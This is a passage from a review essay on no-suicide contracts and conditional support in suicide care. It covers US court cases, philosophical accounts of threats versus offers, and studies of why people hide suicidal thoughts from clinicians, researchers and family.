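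A contract can also create expectations of the clinician. In *Reid v. Altieri* (Florida District Court of Appeal, 2007), a 73-year-old lawyer was in hospital after a suicide attempt and wanted to go home for a family visit. His psychiatrist cancelled the discharge when a nurse reported that he was having suicidal thoughts, but saw him again and let him go under a contract for safety. The patient and his wife promised that he would come back if the thoughts returned, and the psychiatrist agreed that he would then be re-evaluated, and admitted if suicidal.

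The patient kept his promise. After the family weekend he told his wife he was having suicidal thoughts, and they went to the hospital, where he told two staff members that he was suicidal. One of them, who was new to the job, decided he did not meet the criteria for admission and sent him home. The psychiatrist found out late that evening and left the matter until morning. The next day the patient denied any suicidal thoughts to a physician's assistant who knew nothing about the contract or the attempt. He died the day after that.

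The hospital settled before trial. The jury put 99.99% of the fault on the hospital and 0.01% on the psychiatrist who made the contract. The appeal court let this stand and said the jury could have cleared him. The judges also described a contract for safety as a sign that the doctor knows there is some risk and is "assuming some increased responsibility towards the patient". Critics of contracts can fairly cite this as a warning, but because the psychiatrist bore so little of the blame, the case is stronger evidence that a promise to seek help is of little use if the service does not respond.

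The most promising way to use a contract as a defence is to argue that the patient broke it. In *Hobart v. Shin* (Illinois Appellate Court, 1997), a 27-year-old student had agreed to call her psychiatrist if she became upset, and had the psychiatrist's pager number. She became severely depressed again after someone stole a backpack containing her class notes. Her mother urged her to call her doctors, but she refused because she was afraid of going back to hospital. She died two days after the theft.

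The student's mother sued her daughter's family doctor over his prescribing and his failure to tell the psychiatrist about it. The doctor argued contributory negligence, meaning that the student's own carelessness had helped cause her death. Under Illinois law, a claim fails if the injured person was more than 50% responsible. The psychiatrist, who was not being sued, cited the contract in testimony as evidence that the student had known she had other options. The jury found for the doctor. The appeal court ordered a new trial, holding that a doctor treating a suicidal patient could not blame her for acting in line with her illness.

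In *Hobart v. Shin* (1998), the Illinois Supreme Court restored the verdict. The judges held that a jury may consider the patient's own responsibility unless the patient was "completely devoid of reason", and they cited the student's refusal to contact her doctors as one of the facts that justified doing so in this case. They did not mention the contract. Three of the judges would have ordered a new trial so that a jury could judge the student by what a person in her mental condition was capable of.

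*Patients' Responsibility for Their Suicidal Behavior* (Appelbaum, 2000) argued that any negligence lay in the student's earlier decision not to call her doctors, when she could still have acted otherwise, and not in the suicide itself. On that view, a contract could help a clinician by showing that the patient knew whom to call. But this defence works best for patients who were well enough to keep the agreement, and clinicians usually worry most about those who aren't. In a later case, the Illinois Appellate Court (2012) upheld an order for a new trial because the jury should not have considered the patient's negligence when the evidence supported a finding that she had been completely devoid of reason.

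Other states may not allow the defence at all. Behnke contrasts *Hobart* with *Cowan v. Doering*, in which the New Jersey Supreme Court refused to let hospital staff blame a patient for injuring herself, because they had a duty to prevent such an injury. Stein explains that Florida's supreme court held in 2016 that a psychiatrist's duty of care can extend to preventing an outpatient from harming himself. None of these courts treated a no-suicide contract as a defence in itself, though a handful of appeals cannot show how often a contract deters a family from suing or helps a clinician to settle.

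An insurer can also use a contract against the patient. In the First Circuit's *Doe v. Travelers Insurance Company* (1999), a woman was admitted to hospital with severe depression and suicidal thoughts, and the doctors treating her agreed that she needed to be there. The day after her admission, the insurer refused to pay. Its representative noted that she had reported no suicidal thoughts since entering hospital, that she was willing to "contract" for her safety with the hospital, and that staff were checking on her only every 15 minutes. The insurer was thus using a precaution taken in the hospital as a reason why she did not need to be there. It later agreed to pay for two days. The appeal judges gave special weight to the experts who had seen and treated her, found the refusal unreasonable, and held the insurer responsible for the remaining $23,456.04 of her hospital costs.

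## Requests, offers, threats and conditions

A patient's promise is weaker evidence of safety if the patient knows they will lose something by refusing to make it, and clinicians can create that pressure in several ways. The psychiatrists George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum ranked the pressures clinicians put on reluctant patients in five levels, which Gergel and Szmukler (2016) describe in *The ethics of coercion in community mental health care*. The invented examples below involve a man who wants to leave hospital and a psychiatrist who wants him to stay.

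| Rung | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | An appeal to reasons | She reminds him that his last crisis began two days after he went home |
| Interpersonal leverage | An appeal to the relationship | She says she would be disappointed if he left |
| Inducement, or offer | A benefit if he agrees | She offers him a private room if he stays |
| Threat | A loss if he refuses | She says she will cancel his outpatient appointments if he goes |
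| Compulsion | Force backed by law | She detains him |

A patient loses nothing by ignoring an argument and cannot refuse detention, so neither persuasion nor compulsion involves a condition. Conditional support falls between the two. If a psychiatrist would be disappointed by a patient's refusal, her approval is conditional, but her support is not as long as the patient's care stays the same.

In *The use of leverage in community mental health*, Dunn, Sinclair and colleagues define leverage by three features: something the patient wants, an explicit condition attached to it, and a person the patient believes can carry out that condition. In conditional support, the thing the patient wants is the help itself. The paper cites surveys in which over 50% of American outpatients and 30% of British ones had experienced leverage involving housing, money, contact with their children or the criminal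 justice system.

### The baseline test

Whether a condition is an offer or a threat depends on what we compare it with. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article shaped most later work on coercion, distinguished two baselines, as Kiener explains in *Coercion*. The statistical baseline is what would normally happen, and the moral baseline is what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with an ordinary morning, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave.

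Nozick thought the right baseline was the one the person receiving the proposal would prefer. Alan Wertheimer, whose theory Szmukler and Appelbaum adopted, used the moral baseline, so a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than they are entitled to be, and otherwise an offer. He counted a threat as coercive only if the person had no reasonable alternative to giving in. *When Treatment Pressures Become Coercive* (Hempeler et al., 2024) gives the example of a cashier who hands over the contents of the till because someone threatens to take one of her sandwiches. On Wertheimer's account this threat is not coercive, because she could reasonably have let the sandwich go.

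The clinician's professional duties largely determine what a patient is entitled to. Dunn, Maughan and colleagues argue in *Threats and offers in community mental health care* (2011) that threatening to neglect such a duty is wrong, however much the patient gains by complying. The later guidance by Dunn and colleagues includes the case of Jack, whose team will find him housing if he stops using cannabis. If concern for his wellbeing and his parents' safety gives the team a duty to provide that help, it should find him housing whether or not he stops.

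Gergel and Szmukler also reject threats to withhold what the law or a duty of care guarantees, and threats the clinician could not carry out. They are more open to a truthful warning that refusal will lead to lawful compulsory admission. The 2007 code of practice for the UK's Mental Health Act told clinicians not to use the threat of detention to obtain consent. But a patient who gives in to such a threat may keep more freedom than a detained patient.

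The words of a proposal do not always show how a patient will understand it. Hempeler and colleagues imagine Alex, a man with schizophrenia whose psychiatrist urges him to stay in hospital. She has no legal grounds to keep him and makes no threat, but there is a restraint bench in the corner and a security guard outside the door. Alex agrees to stay because he expects staff to stop him from leaving by force. By Wertheimer's test, nobody coerced him. Hempeler and colleagues think the psychiatrist unintentionally coerced him, because he had good reason to believe that refusing would cost him his freedom.

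Such misunderstandings seem to be common. In a London study they cite, two-thirds of voluntary patients were unsure whether they were free to leave. In two other studies, nurses said they had used only persuasion in more than half the cases where patients reported coercion.

A patient who wrongly expects to be detained for disclosing suicidal thoughts has the same reason to hide them as a patient who is right to expect it. Whether the fear is justified therefore matters for judging whether the clinician has wronged the patient, but not for predicting whether the patient will be honest. Even a legitimate condition can discourage honesty, so passing the baseline test does not show that a condition is safe.

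### Five hard cases

A therapist who asks for a promise, but will see the patient next week whatever the answer, is making a request. The patient may not know this. Kroll warned in Psychiatric Times that a patient who has to promise at a first meeting may think the clinician cares more about legal self-protection than about understanding him. Such a patient may also suspect that refusing will have consequences. The therapist can remove that doubt by saying that the sessions will continue either way.

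Carter (2024), in *No-Harm Contracting*, points out that safety-plan templates from the British charity Samaritans contain phrases such as "I will call". These phrases sound like promises, but they do not make support conditional. The plan becomes a condition only if someone withholds help from a person who will not write one.

If the therapist refuses to book a session without the promise, her help depends on it. This is a threat to a patient already in her care, assuming she has a duty not to drop a suicidal patient without arranging other care. It may be an offer to someone she has never treated, since she did not owe him a place. He may still have little choice if she is the only therapist he can afford. Kiener describes a long dispute over whether offers can coerce. Joel Feinberg thought they could if the alternative was unacceptable, even when the person making the offer had not caused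 the predicament.

A discharge that depends on a promise is different because a patient who refuses gets more care, of a kind he does not want. Hempeler and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which staff tell a patient to take his medication or stay in hospital. If he came voluntarily and has a right to leave, this is a threat. If a court has committed him for six weeks, letting him out early in return for compliance is an offer. It is harder to tell a threat from an offer when the hospital may detain a patient only if he is dangerous to himself, because his right to leave then depends on his risk, and a promise is poor evidence of that risk.

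The teenage phone service that Boehm and Campbell studied traced callers who seemed to be at risk and would not agree to a no-suicide contract, so those callers lost their anonymity. This was a threat if the service had promised anonymity without exceptions, because callers who refused then lost something they were entitled to, but not if it had said that it would trace anyone in serious danger. In both cases, callers who knew the rule had a reason to agree whatever they intended to do. The service could have removed that reason by tracing calls based only on how much danger the caller was in, though callers might then have played down the danger.

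Suppose a man on the phone with a suicidal friend tells her, "I'll keep talking if you call your sister." If he was about to go to bed and had no duty to stay up, this is an offer. But many people would say that a suicidal woman is entitled to a close friend's company that night, and on that view his condition is closer to a threat. He may also be bluffing. One nurse in *Persuasion or coercion?*, a study of community mental health services, said that trust breaks down when staff threaten patients with an eviction they do not mean to carry out. Some of the professionals in *Different forms of informal coercion in psychiatry* thought that interpersonal leverage and inducements could turn into blackmail. Still, the man's aim is good, because if she calls her sister, two people will be helping her.

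### Conditions and limits

Helpers also stop because of limits on what they can do, regardless of how the person acts. The man on the phone may need to sleep, a therapist may not work at weekends, and a phone service may close at midnight. A limit differs from a condition because complying would not bring the help back. If the man has to sleep, he will hang up even if his friend calls her sister, but if he has made the call a condition, he will stay on the line once she makes it.

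A service can sometimes limit its support instead of making it conditional. On the rural crisis line that Kroll described, one patient could prolong her calls by putting off the promise that counsellors had to obtain. Kroll thought it would have been more sensible to limit her to ten minutes an evening or to schedule a brief call every night. She would then have had no reason to withhold the promise. Such a limit suited her because she had never posed a serious threat of suicide, but it would be dangerous for a caller who did.

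Some warnings are predictions rather than conditions or limits. A psychiatrist may tell a patient that, judging by earlier relapses, stopping medication will probably lead to involuntary admission. Gergel and Szmukler call this an "unwelcome prediction". The patient may still hear it as a threat, particularly if the psychiatrist belongs to the team that would decide on admission.

A limit on an employee may be a condition that the employer has chosen. If a counsellor's employer forbids her to continue a conversation unless the caller promises not to attempt suicide, she can truthfully say that she has no choice. But the employer has a choice, and a caller who won't promise still loses the conversation. A helpline's requirement is also a condition, even if the AI assistant cannot override it, because whoever designed the requirement could have decided otherwise.

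Limits can also discourage honesty if they take effect only when someone discloses something. A school counsellor may have to tell parents that a student is suicidal, but the student can avoid this by saying nothing. A helpline's closing time gives callers no reason to hide anything, because it is the same for everyone.

### The argument that conditions backfire

The case against conditions has five steps:

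1. The person values the help.
2. Honesty about suicidal thoughts can cost them that help.
3. Giving a false answer or staying silent is cheap.
4. Some people will therefore conceal their thoughts.
5. People who conceal their risk get less help with it.

If all five are true, a condition leaves some people with less help than they would have had without it.

Some people do value the help, which is all the first premise requires. Hempeler and colleagues quote a patient who felt forced to take pills because staff would otherwise have discharged them while they were too ill to manage at home. Other people don't value it. A man whose family has pushed him into therapy may be glad to lose his next appointment, so a threat to cancel it gives him no reason to lie.

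The second premise fails when honesty brings more help. A patient who admits to a suicide plan may get an earlier appointment or a hospital bed, so someone who wants these has a reason to disclose or even exaggerate. The premise is most plausible when the helper withdraws after a disclosure.

Lying may also be harder on a person than the third premise allows. Someone who came to talk about suicide and then hides it loses that conversation, and may feel guilty and more alone. No-suicide contracts depend on people's reluctance to deceive someone they trust. But saying nothing is easier than lying, and a person who has not yet mentioned suicide can talk about something else.

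The most serious objection is to the fourth step, because people can also do what the helper asks and benefit from it. The woman on the phone may call her sister, who comes over and stays the night. Without the condition, the woman might never have made that call. Some services seem to get good results by attaching conditions to care, so knowing that some people conceal things is not enough to decide whether a condition is worthwhile.

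Concealment may also do less damage than the fifth premise suggests. A therapist can treat depression without knowing that the patient is suicidal. The extra precautions that follow a disclosure go mostly to people who would have survived without them, since very few patients whom staff rate as high risk die by suicide. But a therapist can't help a patient plan for a crisis she doesn't know about, and such a plan may spare him an attempt or great distress even if he would have survived without it.

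The argument therefore shows how conditions can harm some people, but not that they do more harm than good. To judge that, we would have to weigh the gains of people who comply against the losses of people who conceal and of people who answer honestly, refuse the condition and lose the help. Suppose 30 people comply and gain 5 units each, 15 conceal and lose 4 each, and 10 refuse and lose 8 each. The gains total 150 and the losses 140, so the condition does slightly more good than harm. If 12 people refuse instead of 10, the losses rise to 156 and the condition does slightly more harm than good.

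### A calculation for one person

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to tell someone she trusts about her suicidal thoughts. She gives being able to talk about them a value of 10. She thinks there is a 20% chance that speaking will lead to something she dreads, such as a hospital stay, which she gives a value of −30. The expected value of speaking is 10 − (0.2 × 30) = 4. Staying silent has a value of 0, so she speaks.

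Now suppose that if she mentions suicide, the other person will end the conversation unless she does something she is unwilling to do. The rest of the conversation is worth 8 to her. Mentioning suicide is now worth 4 − 8 = −4, so she stays silent about it.

If she is willing to comply, her choice depends on how hard complying would be. Suppose the condition is that she call a crisis line. If her fear and embarrassment about calling amount to 3, speaking and then calling has a total value of 4 − 3 = 1, and she does both. If they amount to 5, the total is −1, and she hides her thoughts. The condition can therefore get some people to call while leading those who find calling hardest to hide their thoughts.

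Her decision also depends on how likely she thinks the dreaded consequence is. If she put the chance at 5% instead of 20%, the expected loss would be only 1.5. Speaking would then be worth 10 − 1.5 − 8 = 0.5, and she would speak even though it ended the conversation. If the real chance is low, telling people so may offset some of the harm of a condition.

The numbers are invented, and people in crisis do not make calculations like this. The calculation also leaves out the discomfort of hiding something and any good the crisis line might do her. It may understate how much she would mind losing the conversation, since Gergel and Szmukler point to research on loss aversion, the tendency to give more weight to losing something than to gaining the same thing.

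### Reactance

Some people may refuse a condition, or hide their thoughts to avoid it, even when they would lose almost nothing by complying. One reason is psychological reactance, the drive people feel to restore a freedom when they sense that someone is threatening it. Brehm first described it in 1966 (Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, 2015, *Understanding Psychological Reactance*). *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* includes not committing to any position among these freedoms. A clinician who asks a patient who is still undecided to promise to stay alive threatens that freedom.

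The evidence that reactance matters in treatment is indirect. The meta-analysis *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level* combined 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients. Patients prone to reactance did better with less directive therapists, by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, a large effect. *Resistance, reactance, and misinterpretation* (Siegel, Lienemann and Rosenberg, 2017) reports that some attempts to persuade people with depression to seek help have had the opposite effect. Making help conditional is different from telling someone to seek it, but it adds a penalty for refusing and could well provoke more resistance.

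If people hide the truth because they would be penalised for honesty, a helper can make the condition easier to meet or the penalty smaller. If they hide it because they resent the demand, an easier demand may not help much, and it might work better to let them choose between calling a crisis line, contacting a relative and continuing the conversation.

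## What people hide when disclosure has a price

The case against conditional support rests on the assumption that people hide suicidal thoughts when they fear the consequences of admitting to them. Two studies in which the consequences differed are consistent with this, and many people who have kept such thoughts from a therapist say they feared what would happen. But a randomised experiment with a milder consequence found no overall effect. Most of this research is about the fear that parents will find out or that a hospital stay will follow. None of it varied the risk of losing the helper, which is the consequence that conditional support adds.

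### Studies that changed the consequences

Lothen-Kline, Howard and colleagues (2003), in *Truth and consequences*, asked adolescents aged 12 to 17 about suicidal thoughts during a prevention study that followed them over time. Some were promised confidentiality. Others learned from the consent form that the researchers might have to tell their parents or other professionals if they reported being suicidal. According to Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo and colleagues (2013), in *Observational research with adolescents*, 8% reported suicidal thoughts when promised confidentiality, and 1% did when they expected their parents to hear.

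If suicidal thoughts were equally common in both groups, the warning stopped about seven in eight of the adolescents who would otherwise have reported them from doing so. *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings* (Fox, Bettis and colleagues, 2021) cites the result as "7% less likely", but a fall from 8% to 1% is seven percentage points, or almost 90%. How much of the drop is due to the warning depends on how similar the two groups were in other ways, and neither of the papers that cite the result describes how the researchers decided which adolescents got the warning.

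In *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts*, Anestis and Green (2015) avoided that problem by questioning the same people twice. They gave 789 members of the US National Guard, a part-time military reserve, two measures of current suicidal thoughts. The soldiers knew that their answers to one could get them referred to on-site military mental health professionals, who would not see their answers to the other. On the measure that could lead to a referral, 6.0% reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 9.4% on the more private one.

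Of the soldiers who reported suicidal thoughts on the private measure, 61.5% denied them on the one that could lead to a referral. But 39.0% of those who reported such thoughts on the referral measure denied them on the private one, so not every mismatch should be counted as concealment. About 29 soldiers reported suicidal thoughts on both measures, 45 only on the private one and 18 only on the referral one. Those 18 were not hiding suicidal thoughts from the professionals. They may have read the two sets of questions differently or answered carelessly, and some of the 45 probably did the same. Subtracting 18 from 45 leaves 27 soldiers, or 3.4% of the sample, as a rough estimate of how many kept quiet because of the possible referral.

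Even that estimate depends on the order of the questions, which Anestis and Green did not vary. People may answer a second set of questions about suicide differently from the first, regardless of who will read their answers. The comparison also doesn't show which consequence the soldiers feared, though Anestis and Green suspected they were worried about their careers. The private measure found more suicidal soldiers but, unlike the other measure, could not lead to a referral.

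*Effectiveness of emergency department-based and initiated youth suicide prevention interventions* (Balasa, Lightfoot and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial, published by King in 2012, of 245 adolescents in an emergency department who were about to fill in a suicide-risk questionnaire. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. They told 112 to expect a 20-minute conversation afterwards with a trained member of staff, and told the other 133 that there would be no in-person follow-up. They expected the first group to admit to less.

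Expecting a conversation did not reduce reported suicidal ideation. Scores were 0.13 of a standard deviation higher in the group expecting one, and the 95% confidence interval of −0.12 to 0.38 rules out all but a small reduction. Adolescents whose families did not receive public assistance reported significantly more ideation if they expected the conversation. This subgroup result could easily be a fluke, but it is what we would expect if some of these teenagers wanted to talk to someone. A 20-minute conversation is a much milder prospect than a call to one's parents, and for some people it may not be a deterrent at all.

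### When an honest answer brings a phone call

Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, studied a consequence somewhere between these. In ecological momentary assessment, people answer short questionnaires on their phones several times a day. The participants were American adults who had thought about killing themselves in the past six months. For 30 days they rated their suicidal thoughts three times a day, on a scale from 1 to 5. If someone rated active suicidal thoughts at 3 or more, a researcher tried to phone within 12 hours to assess the risk.

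Afterwards, 94 participants answered questions about how honest they had been. Of the 81 who remembered having suicidal thoughts while filling in a questionnaire, 48 (59%) had rated the thoughts lower than was accurate or hidden them altogether, and 26 had done so more than once.

Knorr and Ammerman asked about several feared consequences separately. Of the 49 participants who had considered hiding their thoughts completely, 39 did not want the researchers to contact them, 27 feared that emergency services would come to check on them, and about a third feared involuntary hospital care. One participant who had considered giving a lower rating wrote in a fear of being excluded from the study. The list of reasons did not include this fear, so others may have had it without writing it in.

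These fears were mostly out of proportion to what happened. The researchers completed 78 calls with 33 people, and none of the calls ended with police involvement or a hospital stay. They had also explained at the start that questionnaire answers alone would not lead to a visit from emergency services, but more than half of those who considered hiding their thoughts still feared one.

Every participant's answers could trigger a call, so without a comparison group we can't attribute the whole 59% to the calls. Some people would have played down their thoughts on any questionnaire. When Knorr and Ammerman later asked what would make people comfortable reporting suicidal thoughts, 43 gave a usable answer. Of these, 23 said they would be fully comfortable only without some of the safety procedures, but three said that knowing the team would check in had made them more comfortable.

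It is unclear whether people who avoided a call lost much by doing so. When someone's ideation was higher than usual, a completed call lowered their next score by only 0.27 points on a scale from 4 to 20, compared with similar occasions without a call. But 18 of the 33 people who took a call made or reviewed a safety plan, and a questionnaire a few hours later would not show whether the plan helped in a later crisis.

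### Why people in therapy keep quiet

Many people in therapy hide suicidal thoughts from their therapist, even though they have already decided to seek help. Blanchard and Barry Farber surveyed 547 therapy clients, and 31% said they had at some time lied to their therapist about suicidal thoughts (Blanchard, 2017, *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy*).

Blanchard then asked 107 clients who had concealed such thoughts to explain why, in their own words and by choosing from a list. Nearly three-quarters cited practical consequences. The most common was being hospitalized against their will, which they thought was likely if they told. Others feared unwanted medication, upsetting people they loved, or damage to their career or schooling. Shame and embarrassment also mattered, but less.

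He also asked 64 of them what their therapist could do to help them be honest. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or controlled, and many wanted to know how likely a hospital stay would be. Some said nothing would help. Most felt that hiding their thoughts had not affected their therapy, though a quarter thought it had slowed their progress. These clients are not neutral judges of what they missed, and Blanchard could not tell how many of them had been at serious risk.

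Young people seem to worry more about who else will find out. *Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional in the past year. Of those who answered the question, 191 (39%) had never told the professional about the thoughts. Their most common reason, which 133 gave, was concern that the professional would not keep the information confidential. McGillivray and colleagues report this as 25.9% of the whole sample, but they asked only people who had not disclosed, so the share of those asked is closer to 70%.

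McGillivray and colleagues did not include hospitalization in the list of reasons participants could choose from. It came up only in write-in answers, where 7 of the 20 participants who named something that would help them disclose wanted assurance that they would not be hospitalized. If the two surveys had used the same list, Blanchard's clients might have ranked confidentiality higher, and these young people might have ranked hospitalization higher.

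Many of the other reasons for not disclosing had nothing to do with feared consequences. In the Australian survey, 81 people said that suicidal thoughts interfered with their lives less than other problems did, 80 expected the thoughts to pass, and 61 had never been asked. Some people may also have had less to disclose, since those who kept quiet had milder ideation on average than those who had told (10.4 against 13.9 on a 50-point scale), and fewer of them had ever attempted suicide (28% against 59%). But McGillivray and colleagues asked about thoughts and treatment over the same year, so some participants may not have been suicidal while they were in treatment.

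Direct questions can lead some people to disclose suicidal thoughts they had hidden. Blanchard cites a study of 355 clients at a college counselling centre, 13.8% of whom denied suicidal ideation on an intake form but admitted it when a counsellor carried out a full assessment. Talking to a counsellor is less private than ticking a box, so if people kept quiet only because they feared the consequences, fewer should have admitted it in conversation than on the form.

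The largest of these surveys gives the least support to the idea that people conceal suicidal thoughts mainly because of practical consequences. In *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had ever had suicidal thoughts whether they had ever denied or concealed them from a doctor or clinician. The share who said yes ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States. The most common type of reason, at 35.6%, was "negative internal experiences", which covers people's own feelings rather than what the clinician might do.

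The differences between countries are hard to interpret. Americans may have more to fear from an honest answer, such as a hospital bill. They may also have had more chances to conceal suicidal thoughts, because people can deny them to a doctor only if they see one who asks. A low rate of concealment in a country could therefore mean that patients there trust their doctors, or that the subject seldom comes up.

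### When a therapist tells the parents

Fox and colleagues recruited more than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 through Instagram advertisements. All had received mental health treatment and had a history of self-injury, suicidal thoughts or suicide attempts. Their most common reason for not being honest with a therapist was worry that the therapist would tell their parents, followed by worry about going to hospital.

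For many, the first worry had already come true. Of the 778 participants Fox and colleagues could classify, 64 had only had therapists who told their parents without permission or forced them to do it themselves. Another 155 had only had therapists who told their parents with permission or helped them do it, 456 had experienced both kinds of disclosure, and 103 had experienced neither.

The 64 participants whose therapists had only acted without their agreement reported the most hiding and lying afterwards, and thought themselves the least likely to tell a therapist in future. Participants who had experienced both kinds hid more than those who had experienced neither, but were just as willing to disclose again. Those whose therapists had always involved them mostly reported no effect on their relationships with therapists or parents, and many said they had become more open in therapy.

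If this pattern is causal, the harm comes less from parents finding out than from the young person having no say in it, which would fit with reactance. But confounding by indication is a problem here, as it was with contracts. Therapists probably override a teenager's wishes most often when the danger is greatest or when the teenager refuses to involve anyone, and a teenager who refuses may already be inclined to hide things. Fox and colleagues also relied on participants' memories, and 95% of the participants who gave their sex at birth were female.

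Some young people hide self-injury by not seeking help at all. Adolescents interviewed for *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* described mandated reporting, a legal duty to pass on certain disclosures, as a reason to tell no one that they injured themselves. One said that the rule "kind of prevented me from ever looking for resources". Surveys of therapy clients miss this form of concealment because they don't include people who stay away from therapy.

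### Adolescents who tell nobody

In *Characterizing Silence*, Spears, Shin and Cha (2025) surveyed 154 American adolescents who had been suicidal at some point and had kept this from at least one person they were otherwise close to. Of these, 43 (28%) had told none of their family or peers. Spears and colleagues left out 30 adolescents who had told everyone in their lives. Including them lowers the 28% to 23%.

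This is close to what other researchers have found. In Fox and colleagues' sample, 22% of those with suicidal thoughts had never told anyone about them. *Characteristics of Disclosure of Suicidal and Nonsuicidal Behaviors in a Clinical Sample* puts the figure at 25% for adolescents in a crisis unit, though one might expect it to be lower there because a parent or guardian has to be present at admission.

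Spears and colleagues asked each adolescent to pick the person they confided in most but had not told about being suicidal, and to rate possible reasons from 0 to 4. Not wanting to worry the person had the highest average, 3.2. Fear of being hospitalised averaged 1.9, and fear of unwanted treatment 1.8. A parent or friend can't admit anyone to hospital, so it makes sense that fear of hospitalisation mattered less here than it did to Blanchard's therapy clients.

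The adolescents who had told nobody felt closer to the person they had picked than the others felt to theirs. Spears and colleagues suggest that closeness can make someone more afraid of being a burden. These adolescents had also had suicidal thoughts more often, unlike the Australians who had stayed silent, whose ideation was milder. A single survey can't show whether never telling anyone cut them off from support that would have made the thoughts less frequent, or whether frequent thoughts made them more reluctant to speak.

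### How the other person responds

How much disclosure helps depends partly on the response. In *Impact of Perceived Responses to Suicide-Related Disclosure on Future Suicide Ideation*, Sullivan, Rombola and colleagues (2025) interviewed 119 people aged 12 to 19 recruited from hospitals and clinics after suicidal ideation or an attempt. Of these, 47 had not disclosed it, 51 had disclosed it and found the response supportive, and 21 had disclosed it and found the response unsupportive.

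Over the next 12 months, those who had received a supportive response had lower odds of attempting suicide than those who had not. But Sullivan and colleagues found no association between the response and later suicidal ideation. They also found no association with feeling like a burden or feeling that one does not belong, which they had expected to explain any benefit.

A supportive reply might make an attempt less likely without reducing suicidal thoughts, for example because a parent then keeps a closer watch. The result could also be due to chance, since it rests on 72 people who had disclosed, only 21 of whom had a bad experience. And families that respond well to a teenager's disclosure are probably more helpful in other ways too. The finding is a reason to care about how helpers respond, but we can't tell from it what would happen if a helper responded by setting a condition.

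### Do people under a contract hide a relapse?

Critics of no-suicide contracts predict that a patient who promises to stay safe and then becomes suicidal again will hide it, because admitting it would feel like breaking the promise. This is clinical opinion, and the review *Safety Planning* expresses much the same view. The outcome studies of contracts did not test it, because none compared what patients told their clinician with what they said in confidence.

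Most of the 76 patients who died by suicide in hospital had denied suicidal thoughts at their last interview, but the hospital figures don't show whether denial was more common among those with no-suicide contracts.

In the Army trial, soldiers with a contract reported more suicidal ideation six months later than soldiers with a crisis response plan. Widespread hiding among the soldiers with a contract would have produced the opposite result. But they were speaking to an evaluator rather than to the social worker, and their care had never depended on a promise. A patient could be more likely to hide suicidal thoughts if they had to tell the person they made a promise to and might lose something by breaking it.

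### From confidentiality to conditional support

Someone may dread one consequence of disclosure and hardly mind another, whether it is hospital care, a visit from the police, a call to their parents or the loss of a helper. The table shows which of these consequences each study covered and how close it came to addressing the loss of a helper.

| Study | Costs it covered | Closest it came to losing the helper |
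|---|---|---|
| Lothen-Kline and colleagues | Parents or other professionals being told | Not covered |
| Anestis and Green | Referral to military mental health professionals | Not covered |
| King's trial, in Balasa and colleagues | A 20-minute conversation with staff | Not covered |
| Knorr and Ammerman | A researcher's call, a visit from emergency services, hospital | One person's fear of exclusion from the study |
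| Blanchard | Hospital, medication, others finding out, career or schooling | Fear of the therapist's judgment |
| McGillivray and colleagues | Loss of confidentiality, with hospital only in written answers | Fear of the professional's judgment |
| Fox and colleagues | Parents being told, hospital | Harm to the relationship after a therapist told parents |
| Spears and colleagues | Hospital, unwanted treatment, being judged | Fear of damaging the relationship |

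The most relevant figure comes from Spears and colleagues, whose participants rated "I did not want it to damage our relationships" 2.4 out of 4 on average as a reason for keeping quiet, compared with 1.9 for fear of hospital. So at least some young people keep quiet to protect a relationship they value. But they were thinking of parents, relatives and friends, and damaging one of those relationships is different from having a helper withhold support until a condition is met.

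Conditional support may cause less concealment than the threat of hospital or of a call to one's parents, because losing a conversation is usually a smaller loss than losing one's freedom. It is also easier to undo, since someone who faces a condition can still meet it and keep the help, whereas a teenager can't take back what a researcher has told her parents.

On the other hand, a hospital stay is only a possible result of disclosing suicidal thoughts, and often an unlikely one. But if a helper always applies a condition, anyone unwilling to comply is certain to lose that helper. A person with nobody else to talk to may also mind this loss more than a therapy client with a family and a doctor would.

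The existing studies make it likely that a condition would lead some people to hide suicidal thoughts, but they give no basis for estimating how many. The National Guard comparison suggests a way to find out. Researchers could choose a service that already attaches a condition and give its users two questionnaires in random order, one that their helper will read and one that the helper will never see. They could then do the same at a similar service without a condition. A wider gap between the two sets of answers at the service with the condition would be fairly direct evidence that the condition was causing concealment.

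## Where services attach conditions to care, and where conditions work

Several services make care, privileges or payments depend on what a person does, and researchers have measured the effects of some of these conditions. Paying people for drug-free urine tests increases abstinence while the payments last. Requiring homeless people to become sober before they can have a flat has worked much less well. There is less evidence from suicide care, and hardly any on services that withdraw help after self-harm.

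### Discharge and lost privileges

A service that discharges people for self-harm makes its care conditional on their stopping. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidelines for England's health service. *New guidance for self-harm*, by members of the committee that developed its self-harm guideline, describes how services used to shame or punish people who harmed themselves, or withhold care from them, in the belief that they wanted attention. Patients' accounts show that this still happens.

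The committee also knew from experience that people can lose social care after self-harm. According to NICE's *Rationale and impact*, the committee strongly discouraged this "despite the lack of evidence", because people then go without care they need. No trial seems to have compared discharge after self-harm with continued care. A service's own figures would not show which is better, because the service no longer sees whether people harm themselves after it discharges them.

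There is some favourable evidence on withdrawing privileges. Jones questioned young psychiatric inpatients who had been suicidal and whose ward privileges depended on keeping a written no-suicide agreement. They said it had helped them change their suicidal behaviour, though they were only moderately interested in continuing it after they left.

Jones and colleagues later reviewed incident sheets from a children's and adolescents' unit in Utah that had begun using contracts to decide how closely to supervise each patient. Adolescents could write their own contracts, and younger children earned lighter supervision by showing specific behaviours. Staff followed a decision tree and never stopped monitoring anyone. The share of patients involved in a suicidal incident was 1.94% in the two and a half years before the system began and 0.17% in the three and a half years afterwards.

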